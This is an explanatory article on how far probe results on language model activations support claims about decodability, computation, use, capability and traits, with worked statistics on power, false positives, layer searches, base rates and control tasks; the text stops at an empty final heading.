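# Evaluating claims about a language model's internal capabilities from noisy probe results

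## What a probe measures and what is claimed from it

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It computes many intermediate numbers for each prediction, and anyone who has the model's files can record them. Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from those numbers. From about 2016 to 2019, researchers used probes mostly to study whether a network carried information about grammar or sentence length. They now also use them to study whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, or a test from ordinary use.

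A probe usually produces an accuracy figure. Papers tend to make much stronger claims from it, such as that the model "represents" or "knows" a property, or has some ability. Readers need to know how the researcher got the figure to judge whether it supports the claim.

### From text to activations

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, calls this starting point layer 0. At layer 0, the list depends only on the token and its position, so "bank" has the same numbers in "river bank" and "savings bank".

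The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions (this is how "bank" can pick up something from "river"), and a small network called an MLP, which works on each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out how the two combine. Leaving out some rescaling, it is a sum:

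> list after this layer = list after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output

An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one word position. In a large model, the list has thousands of entries. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

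Each layer adds to the numbers that represent a word instead of replacing them, so a probe can still read information from the starting numbers forty layers later, even if no layer ever used it.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot on a language model, and a researcher wants to know whether the model's activations carry information about which customer messages are complaints. The researcher collects 1,000 messages, labels them by hand, runs them through the model and saves a middle layer's activation at the last token of each message. The researcher then trains a probe on 800 of these examples and holds out the other 200 for testing.

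A *linear probe* multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Take an activation of only two numbers, with weights (2, −1) and a threshold of 1. A message with activation (1.5, 0.5) scores

> 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5

which is above 1, so the probe labels it a complaint. A message with activation (0.4, 0.6) scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the probe labels it as something else.

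Training searches for good weights and a good threshold. Usually, the probe turns the distance from the threshold into a probability (the score of 2.5 becomes 0.82, the score of 0.2 becomes 0.31), and an algorithm adjusts the weights until these probabilities match the 800 labels as closely as possible. The language model itself doesn't change. The trained probe is then tested on the 200 messages that were set aside. This test matters a lot because a probe with thousands of weights can often fit 800 labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random.

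A *difference-in-means direction* requires no search for weights. If complaints have an average activation of (1.3, 0.35) and the other messages average (0.3, 0.85), subtracting the second from the first gives (1.0, −0.5). In this example, that vector points the same way as the trained weights, so both would rank messages identically. On real data, the two directions usually differ somewhat.

Unlike accuracy, *AUROC* doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If three complaints score 2.5, 1.8 and 0.6, and three other messages score 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, the complaint scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

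A probe only reads a model's activations, while an *intervention* changes them as the model runs so that the researcher can observe the effect on the output. In *concept injection*, the researcher scales the activation pattern for a concept and adds it to the model's activations at some layer. The remaining layers then compute from the altered activations.

### Five claims from one reading

Say the probe labels 180 of the 200 held-out messages correctly. Any of these sentences might then appear in a paper:

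- Whether a message is a complaint is *decodable* from the activations.
- The model *computed* this, and did not merely inherit it from the words of the message.
- The model *uses* the information when it writes a reply.
- The model has a *general capability* to recognise complaints.
- The model has a *stable trait*, such as a tendency to placate unhappy customers, that survives a change of prompt.

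The accuracy figure directly measures only decodability, and 90 per cent accuracy can't be interpreted without a baseline. If nine messages in ten are not complaints, a program that always answers "no" is also 90 per cent accurate. The probe should also be simple, because a sufficiently flexible one can learn to compute the property from its input. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary. Negative results are harder to interpret than positive ones because, as Braun notes, a linear probe that finds nothing shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that layer and position. Decodability is enough for some purposes. Someone who uses a probe to sort complaints into a separate queue needs it to classify messages accurately, and can mostly ignore what the model does with the information.

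Testing the claim that the model computed the property requires an *input-only baseline*, a predictor that sees the text, or its layer 0 numbers, and none of the later computation. Complaints contain words like "refund" and "broken". If a word-counting program reaches 87 per cent accuracy, then most of the probe's 90 per cent was available from the text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case. A probe could tell with 98.2 per cent accuracy on which side of the model's training cutoff a question fell, but features of the text alone gave 94.0 to 95.2 per cent, mostly because the questions mentioned years. The paper calls the probe's result "not evidence of internals". *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a grammatical example, in which a probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85 per cent accuracy may only be detecting which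 word is present.

Everything in an activation is a function of the input, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any probe on any model. An input-only baseline therefore has to be simple, and the researcher should state how simple, since this is a judgement call. A more informative test uses cases where the wording doesn't match the property. For example, "Lovely, a third kettle that doesn't boil" is a complaint without the usual vocabulary, and "my old one was broken, this one's great" is praise that contains a word typical of complaints. Rising accuracy across layers should be treated with caution as a sign of computation, because Braun found that, in one comparison, the accuracy with which probes could read surface differences between two sets of text varied by up to 29.1 points from layer to layer.

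Testing whether the model *uses* the information requires an intervention, because use is a matter of cause and effect. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. One way to test for use is to delete the probe's direction. For the activation (1.5, 0.5) and the weights (2, −1), this means subtracting half the weight vector, which leaves (0.5, 1.0). The new score is 2 × 0.5 − 1.0 = 0. The same procedure gives every other message a score of 0, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. If the chatbot now stops apologising to people who complain, while its other replies stay much the same, the model was probably using the information. If it goes on apologising, that doesn't show the information was unused, because the model may carry the same information in other directions or along other routes.

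A researcher can also run the reverse test, copying the complaint component into a neutral message or injecting the direction, and check whether an apology appears. But the direction may represent anger or message length as well as, or instead of, complaint, and any of these could produce an apology. At a minimum, injecting an unrelated direction at the same strength should not have the same effect.

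Philosophers have proposed criteria for when an activation represents a property, and the two accounts described here both require more than decodability. Harding's criteria, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), include that the model uses the activation and that the activation can misrepresent the property. For example, when the model mistakes a sarcastic compliment for a sincere one, the activation should encode the compliment as sincere, and that error should help explain the bad reply. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation requirement, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation by themselves explain nothing about success and failure.

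Papers often word their claims more strongly than their methods justify. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 185 claims from 50 papers and judged that 53.5 per cent could be read as stronger than the method behind them supports. This figure is rough, because language models did most of the annotation and it falls to 47 per cent if one excuses conventional phrasing such as "the circuit". It also concerns only wording, so it does not mean that half the findings are wrong. Under the paper's scheme, showing that an intervention changes replies on average over a set of prompts does not establish what would have happened on one particular message, or that the model has no other way of producing the same reply.

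A claim that a model has a *general capability* goes beyond the data altogether. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and they spend most of the paper defining "trying" for a machine. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability more operationally, as performance that stays above a baseline across a range of queries and prompts and survives small changes to them. Under either definition, the evidence has to come from varied tasks. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether someone can spot forged Ming vases using only Yuan vases, where success is evidence only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Similarly, results from a probe trained on one shop's emails are evidence about complaints in general only to the extent that those emails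 resemble other complaints. Causal evidence from a narrow setting doesn't establish a general capability either. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against attributing a meaningful role to a component merely because a probe can decode something from it and the behaviour fails without it.

A *stable trait* must hold when the prompt changes, and results from behavioural tests are discouraging. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models. On many items, changing the prompt without changing its meaning accounted for more of the variation in the answers than the personality the model had been told to adopt. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far assertive wording sways models and found an effect of 42.5 percentage points with one family of prompts and 20.1 with another. A claim about a trait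 therefore needs tests with several wordings, preferably chosen in advance, and a comparison of the spread across wordings with the difference that the trait is supposed to explain. Reading activations may help. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a personality score computed from activations that changed less under rewording than questionnaire scores did, although a stable score can still measure something other than the trait.

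The five claims don't strictly build on one another. A model can use a property that it inherited directly from the input, and a good behavioural test can establish a capability without anyone examining the model's internals. But it is a mistake to present evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

### Four ways a finding can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) sorts the failures of such findings into four types. The title refers to a brain-scanning demonstration in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. Distinguishing the types is useful mainly because they need different remedies.

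*Estimation error* is ordinary measurement noise. A probe's accuracy varies with the choice of training messages and the random starting point, and a researcher who tries forty layers and reports the best one tends to report a layer that scored well partly by chance. Researchers can address this by repeating the measurement, using larger samples and correcting for multiple attempts.

More data does not fix a *poorly fitting explanation*. The best straight line through a year of daily temperatures is nearly flat, and it is wrong in both January and July no matter how many years of data one adds. If a model stores a property in a curved or scattered form, even the best linear probe can fit poorly for the same reason. The remedy is to report how much the best available explanation leaves unexplained, and then perhaps to look for a different kind of explanation.

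Sometimes *several explanations fit equally well*. Suppose a customer paid 12 euros for three coffees and two cakes. Coffee could cost 2 euros and cake 3, or coffee could cost 3 and cake 1.50. A second receipt with a different mix would settle the prices. Méloux and colleagues regard this as the deepest of the four problems. For probes, it arises because many different weightings can predict the same labels, and researchers usually respond by restricting which weightings they allow. For interventions, it arises because a large network often has several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself, so researchers need more varied and better targeted interventions to tell the routes apart.

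Finally, *the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about*, even if the measurement is accurate. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a paper that measures whether a concept is linearly decodable and reports that the network computes it. Collecting more messages will not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Running the same analysis on a network with randomised weights catches many such cases, because a network that never learned anything should not pass a test for what a network has learned.

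## Detection limits, false positives and base rates in worked numbers

Estimation error is the easiest of these failures to quantify, and a researcher can do much of the calculation before collecting any data. Suppose the shop now wants to know whether its chatbot's activations carry information about refund fraud, meaning refund requests for goods that arrived in perfect condition. Fraudsters try to write like honest customers, so any signal is probably weak. The model has 32 layers. A researcher trains a probe on one set of labelled requests and tests it on 100 others, 50 fraudulent and 50 honest, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy on average.

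### The weakest signal a study can find

The scores of a probe that has learned nothing scatter around 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, so 54 is unremarkable. The usual pass mark is the lowest score that guessing reaches at most 5 per cent of the time. For 100 requests this is 59 correct answers, because guessing gets at least 59 right 4.4 per cent of the time and at least 58 right 6.7 per cent of the time. The test is one-sided because only scores above chance would count as a finding.

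The scores of a probe that has learned something also scatter, and some of them fall below the pass mark. *Power* is the chance that a study finds an effect of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80 per cent. The detection limit is then the lowest true accuracy that the study would find 80 per cent of the time:

> detection limit ≈ 0.5 + (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5 / √n

A guessing probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √n, where n is the number of test requests. A one-sided 5 per cent test puts the pass mark 1.645 standard deviations above chance, and 80 per cent power needs a further 0.842. With 100 requests, the detection limit is 0.5 + 2.487 × 0.05, or about 62 per cent. With 400, it is about 56 per cent. Because of the square root, halving the detectable margin over chance takes four times as many requests. Detecting a probe with a true accuracy of 52 per cent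 would take about 3,900.

Now suppose the fraud probe's true accuracy is 55 per cent, a real but weak signal. The table shows the results to expect from studies of three sizes.

| Test requests | Correct answers needed | Detection limit | Chance of finding the 55% probe | Average score in the studies that find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 24% | 61.4% |
| 400 | 217 | 56% | 64% | 56.5% |
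| 1,600 | 834 | 53% | 99% | 55.0% |

About three in four of the small studies miss the signal, so a null result from one of them is very little evidence about whether a weak signal exists. If the probe gets 54 out of 100 right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 44 to 64 per cent. That range includes both chance, at 50 per cent, and accuracies high enough for the study to detect reliably. It would be more useful to report that the study found no signal, but would probably have found one if the probe's true accuracy were 62 per cent or higher.

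The last column shows that every small study that detects the signal overstates it. The probe must score 59 or more for a small study to count the signal as a finding. That is 9 points above chance, while the true margin is 5. The studies that pass average 11.4 points above chance, more than twice the true margin. This can happen without any dishonesty. If only the successful studies are published, readers will see a moderately strong effect that other researchers mostly fail to reproduce.

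*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) showed that low statistical power is a common problem in language processing. In its worked example, a new model is truly 2 points more accurate than an old one, and the two models agree on 90 per cent of items. A test set of 500 items has about 25 per cent power to detect the difference, and the studies that do detect it exaggerate it 1.9-fold on average. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80 per cent and the exaggeration is 1.1-fold. At very low power, some significant results point in the wrong direction. For published improvements on a popular set of benchmarks, the paper estimated that only 46 per cent of comparisons had adequate power. On one benchmark with 1,725 test items, the smallest reliably detectable improvement was 1.62 points, while claimed improvements averaged 0.63.

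A probing test set can also be too small to detect a real difference. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined how many test sentences it takes to tell two sets of representations apart. They compared BERT, an early language model, with GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors that ignores context, on whether a probe could read off the tense of a sentence. BERT scored higher, but 1,024 test sentences were too few to detect the difference with 80 per cent power, while 4,096 were enough. On a different task, 256 were enough to tell BERT from a deliberately damaged copy of itself. They also proposed a way to estimate the required amount of data from a small pilot study. It erred on the safe side, but its estimates varied widely between pilots. For the BERT and GloVe comparison, it recommended anywhere from about 158,000 to 4.6 million training sentences,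 when about 16,000 were enough. The formula depends on the difference seen in the pilot, which is itself noisy. It is probably better to decide how large a difference would matter and calculate the sample size from that.

More recent work gives a detection limit for AUROC. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use the fact that an uninformative score has an AUROC that scatters around 0.5 with a known standard deviation:

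> standard deviation = √[ (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀) ]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative test cases. For 50 fraudulent and 50 honest requests this gives 0.058, and multiplying by 2.487 puts the detection limit at an AUROC of about 0.64. For 200 of each it is about 0.57.

Hai and Li also show how a strong signal can look weak because few of the texts contain it. They probed six models for demographic information such as gender. When every sentence mentioned the attribute, the AUROC was 1.000 for every model and attribute. When 30 per cent did, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The reason is simple if the signal is perfectly clear wherever it occurs. A pair of texts then comes out in the right order unless neither text contains the signal, in which case the order is a coin toss. If α is the share of texts with the signal, the best possible AUROC is

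> 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

Suppose one refund request in ten, fraudulent or honest, contains text that reveals which it is. Even an ideal probe would then have an AUROC of 0.595. The study with 100 requests would detect this about half the time, and the study with 400 would detect it more than nine times in ten. A probe trained on limited data does worse than the ideal one. In Hai and Li's simulations, it needed a share of informative texts 2 to 2.5 times as large. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result below the detection limit as "underpowered" rather than as evidence that the model is unbiased.

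All of this assumes that the test items are independent and that a nominal 5 per cent test really has a 5 per cent error rate, and neither assumption is safe. Researchers often split the same data into training and test parts several times and average the results. When Hai and Li did this on pure noise, treating five re-splits as five independent studies produced false positives 22 to 37 per cent of the time. Treating them as one study still gave 7 to 11 per cent, because the probes in a cross-validation share training data. Multiplying the assumed standard deviation by 1.4 brought the rate below 5 per cent. A similar problem arises if the 100 requests come from 20 customers, because requests from the same customer resemble one another. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related items to account for this, and also calculates how many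 items a comparison needs.

### No false positives in 30 trials

The shop mainly wants an alarm, so the researcher raises the probe's threshold until it rarely flags a request, then tests it on 30 honest requests. It flags none of them, but 30 requests are too few to show that the false positive rate is zero.

If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a rate of 10 per cent and 30 trials this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. So a probe that wrongly flags one honest customer in ten would still pass this check about one time in 25. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

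> (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 / n

If a probe raises no false alarms in n independent honest requests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. This gives 10 per cent for 30 requests and 6 per cent for 50 (the exact figures are 9.5 and 5.8). Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 honest requests without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. Thirty rewordings of one request don't count as thirty trials, because a probe that handles one correctly will probably handle the others correctly too.

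The rule also applies to missed fraud. If the probe catches all 30 fraudulent requests in a test, it may still miss up to about 10 per cent of fraud.

### Searching through the layers

So far the researcher has tested one probe at one layer. In practice it costs almost nothing to train a probe at all 32 layers and report the best. If each test has an error rate of a, and none of the m layers carries any information, the chance that at least one of them passes is

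> 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

provided that the layers are independent. With a = 0.05 and m = 32 this comes to 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent. The best of 32 uninformative layers scores about 60 per cent on average on 100 requests, so "60 per cent accuracy at layer 19" is roughly what one should expect to find if there is nothing there.

Layers aren't independent, though. Each one adds to the numbers from the layer before, so if a probe at layer 19 scores well by chance, the probes at layers 18 and 20 have probably been right by chance on many of the same requests. The 32 layers give fewer than 32 independent chances of a false find. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, measured this effect in a 48-layer model that predicts protein structure. They shuffled the labels, so that there was nothing to find, and trained probes at every layer on the same shuffled labels to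 preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers. At least one layer passed a 5 per cent test in 68 to 71 per cent of these runs. Independent layers would have given about 91 per cent, so the 48 layers behaved like 22 to 24 independent ones. If the layers of the shop's model overlap to the same degree, the 81 per cent falls to about 56, which is still far too high an error rate. That figure is a guess, since a language model may well differ from a protein model.

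The overlap also makes it harder to tell at which layer a property first becomes decodable. Requiring a few layers in a row to pass is only a weak safeguard, because neighbouring layers tend to pass by chance together. Requiring three in a row still gave a false find in 12 to 17 per cent of Rahimimovassagh and colleagues' shuffled runs, and requiring five lowered this to 4 to 7 per cent. In a simulation with a weak signal that began at stage 20, the three-layer rule placed its beginning at stage 1.

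The simplest fix is to choose the layer without looking at the test data. The researcher compares the 32 layers by cross-validation within the training requests, picks one and tests only that one on the 100 held-out requests. This leaves a single test, with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for a 32-layer model.

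A researcher who wants to test every layer can instead make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 32 = 0.0016, which keeps the chance of any false find at or below 5 per cent whether or not the layers are independent. This reduces the test's power. The 1.645 in the detection limit becomes 2.955, and the limit for 100 requests rises from 62 to 69 per cent. Because the correction ignores overlap between layers, it is stricter than necessary. A shuffling test takes the overlap into account. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole search, records the best score from any layer, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The real best score has to beat 95 per cent of the shuffled best scores. Braun also uses shuffled labels, but avoids the search by fixing in advance one summary score for the whole model.

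Choosing the layer on test data inflates results by widely varying amounts. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on recordings of brain activity, found that it raised the best score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst case, compared with choosing the layer on separate data. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that appeared to do better than the model's output did worse once the layer was chosen on separate data. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which tried 12 layers per model, found an average inflation of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Inflation is greater with small test sets and weak signals, because the differences between layers are then mostly due to chance. For 32 uninformative layers, the best score averages about 60 per cent with 100 test requests and 55 per cent with 400.

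Researchers search over word positions, types of probe and properties as well as layers, and each adds to m. When Hai and Li ran families of 24 tests on noise, they got at least one false positive 83 to 95 per cent of the time. If each test had a true error rate of 5 per cent, the figure would have been 71 per cent, and most of the excess comes from the cross-validation problem described above. With the wider standard deviation and a Bonferroni correction, it fell to 3 per cent or less in the settings they simulated most. The dead salmon result also came from uncorrected searching, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces it with a randomised language model. Reporting the best layer's score is routine in some research, including the work on whether models can recognise a test, which *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) re-examines. In that work, variation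 in prompt wording adds further error that more test items do not reduce.

### When true cases are rare

Suppose the researcher has avoided all these mistakes and has a much better probe. It detects 95 per cent of fraudulent requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. On a balanced test set, 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. The shop then runs it on 100,000 ordinary requests, of which one in 1,000 is fraudulent.

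There are 100 fraudulent requests and the probe flags 95. There are also 99,900 honest ones, and it flags 999. Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are true, which is about 9 per cent. In general,

> share of alarms that are true = d × π / [ d × π + f × (1 − π) ]

where d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and π the base rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same formula for medical tests, where doctors have the same problem with rare diseases.

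Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if a probe caught every fraud, only 9 per cent of its alarms would be true. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent raises that share to 49 per cent, but by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 honest requests without a false alarm to show that a probe's rate is that low. The earlier check, with no false alarms in 30 requests, is consistent with any false positive rate from zero, where every alarm is true, to 10 per cent, where about 1 per cent are.

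AUROC doesn't reveal the problem, because it is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, which doesn't depend on how common each is. If a paper reports only AUROC or balanced accuracy, readers have to do this calculation themselves, and they need a base rate that is often unknown.

Searching only a group in which real cases are more common can raise the share of alarms that are true. If one in ten refund requests for more than 500 euros is fraudulent, and the probe works equally well on them, 91 per cent of its alarms among those requests are true. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a language model to find mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. Only about one in 1,000 reports was a real case, so almost any false positive rate would have produced more false alarms than real cases. The study therefore corrected for errors only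 within a preselected group of reports, 78 per cent of which were real cases.

The same formula applies to research findings, with a study's power as the detection rate and 5 per cent as the false positive rate. Suppose researchers test 1,000 properties and a linear probe can really decode 100 of them, each as weakly as in the fraud example. With 24 per cent power, they detect 24 of the 100 and get false positives on 45 of the other 900, so about a third of their positive results are true. With 80 per cent power, about two thirds are true. The 100 in 1,000 is invented, and the real proportion is hard to know, but low power makes positive results less trustworthy as well as negative ones.

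### Recovering a true rate from a noisy one

Sometimes we want to know how common a property is rather than which cases have it. Suppose a second shop wants to know what share of its refund requests are fraudulent. The probe performs worse there, detecting 60 per cent of fraudulent requests and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest ones. It flags 6 per cent of all requests.

That 6 per cent is a mixture of true and false alarms. If q is the flagged share, then

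> q = d × π + f × (1 − π)

and solving for the true rate π gives

> π = (q − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978. For the second shop it gives (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.01 / 0.55, or 1.8 per cent, so most of the alarms were false.

The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the true rate is 6 per cent instead of 5, the numerator is zero and so is the estimated fraud. If it is 4 per cent, the estimate doubles to 3.6 per cent. The detection rate matters much less here, since lowering it from 60 to 50 per cent only moves the estimate from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent. Suppose the researcher got the 5 per cent by finding 10 false alarms among 200 honest requests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the false positive rate is then about 2.4 to 9 per cent, and the fraud estimate ranges from zero to about 6 per cent. Estimating the false positive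 rate to within one percentage point would take around 1,800 honest requests.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when d equals f. In that case the probe flags honest and fraudulent requests equally often, so its results can't be used to estimate how many there are of each. When d and f are close but not equal, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability when one language model grades another's outputs.

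In real applications, error rates are often estimated from few examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The false positive rate of 3.2 per cent was based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1 to 9 per cent. The study included this uncertainty in its final intervals. Where the model flagged fewer than 3.2 per cent of pairs, the formula gave a negative estimate, which the study set to zero. Such a zero means the flagged share was no higher than false positives alone would explain, though some of the pairs could still be similar.

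*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that monitored customer-service agents and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of error. The model raised no alarms on one batch of conversations, and the study concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true rate. That is a little too strong in general. If the detection rate is known to be 20 per cent, no alarms in 50 cases limits the flagged share to about 6 per cent and, dividing by the detection rate, the true rate to about 30 per cent. No alarms in 10,000 cases limits the true rate to about 0.15 per cent. But the study could not do this calculation, because it had measured its detection rate per kind of error and needed it per conversational turn. The same difficulty arises whenever researchers measure a detector's error rates on one set of cases and apply them to another, because the correction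 assumes that the rates stay the same.

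## Parts of speech in early language models and the control task

Two language models released in 2018, ELMo and BERT, improved results on many language tasks, and researchers probed them to find out what they had learned. A popular test was part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, here with 45 possible tags. A linear probe on ELMo's activations correctly labels about 97 per cent of words in a standard collection of English news text. Probes for syntax also did well. Many people took such results as evidence that the models had learned grammar, although researchers often acknowledged in their papers that the probe itself might have learned the task.

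That worry is serious for parts of speech because most words nearly always take the same tag. "The" is a determiner wherever it occurs. A probe that can identify each word and has learned its usual tag will score well even if the model has added no information about grammar.

### Giving every word a random tag

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. In the sentence "They record a record", the real tags are pronoun, verb, determiner, noun. If the random draw makes "they" an adjective, "record" a preposition and "a" a verb, the probe has to predict adjective, preposition, verb, preposition. Both uses of "record" have the same tag, as does every other "record" in the training and test sentences.

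The next step is to train the same kind of probe on the same activations, but with the random tags, and test it on new sentences. Information about grammar can't help, because the tags have nothing to do with grammar. The probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. Hewitt and Liang then subtract:

> selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

Suppose one probe gets 95 of 100 test words right with the real tags and 90 with the random ones. Its selectivity is 5, and memorisation could explain most of its success. Another probe gets 94 and 60, for a selectivity of 34. It is much worse at memorising, so its score on the real tags probably depends more on how the activations are organised.

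Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks, which can combine the numbers in an activation in more complicated ways. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

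The large network gains 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so nearly all of its extra capacity goes into memorising. Dropout, a common way of restraining such networks by switching off random parts during training, left the selectivity at 4.1. The large network also often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself, in which case the error reflects the probe more than ELMo.

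Simple probes are not always better, though. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a network reached 92.3 per cent accuracy and a simpler probe 89.0. The network did slightly better on the random version of the task, giving it a selectivity of −0.7, but Hewitt and Liang still think the simpler probe missed some information about sentence structure.

Selectivity also reverses the ranking of ELMo's two layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy from layer 1 and 96.6 per cent from layer 2, and several earlier papers had found the same order. But selectivity is 26.0 at layer 1 and 31.4 at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to layer 1 being closer to the original word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and predict its usual tag.

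This doesn't show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. Accuracy on the random tags is 71.2 per cent at layer 1 and 65.2 at layer 2, so layer 2 is more selective only because words are harder to identify from it. The reversal also doesn't hold for the simpler probe on grammatical dependencies, which was slightly more selective at layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2). It is safer to conclude that a 0.6-point gap in accuracy can't establish which layer encodes more grammar.

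### Should a probe be weak or strong?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They defined probing as estimating how much information an activation R carries about a tag T:

> I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the tag before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. On average, a probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

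An awkward consequence of this definition is that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so in principle one could work backwards from the activations to the sentence. This means that BERT's processing loses no information about the tags, and no processing can add any. A strong enough probe could therefore recover anything that the sentence determines. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe that finds grammar in the activations and one that learns the task.

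Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. In real English, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task removes this ambiguity by giving each word only one random tag. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table with no learned weights. If 4 per cent of test words never appeared in training and the most common tag covers 15 per cent of those, a table that guesses this tag for unknown words scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.85, or 96.6 per cent. They also see no reason to penalise memorising, because learning words is part of learning a language.

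They measured what context adds by comparing BERT with fastText, a table of word vectors that ignores context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Their probe reduced it to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's advantage is 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. For the type of grammatical dependency between two words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent. These results are good evidence that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of whether a model uses context.

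The experiment also exposes a weakness in the theory. In Turkish, BERT appeared to carry 4.2 per cent less information than fastText, which the theory rules out. This happened because real probes learn from limited data, so the estimate is affected by how easily they can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction", but don't offer one. I(T; R) is the same whether a property is plainly laid out or takes another language model to work out, and most people who probe a model want to know which it is.

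Later work found problems on both sides. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt to the model instead of an added classifier. Other tests in the paper suggested that the probe itself contributed little to its results, yet it scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task always comes from the probe. An activation identifies its word, after all, and the random tag depends only on that word. *Pareto Probing* (2020) showed that researchers can game either accuracy or simplicity when it is used as the criterion, and argued for considering the trade-off between them. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that the two kinds of control, randomising the labels and randomising the activations, are equivalent.

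### Counting the bits

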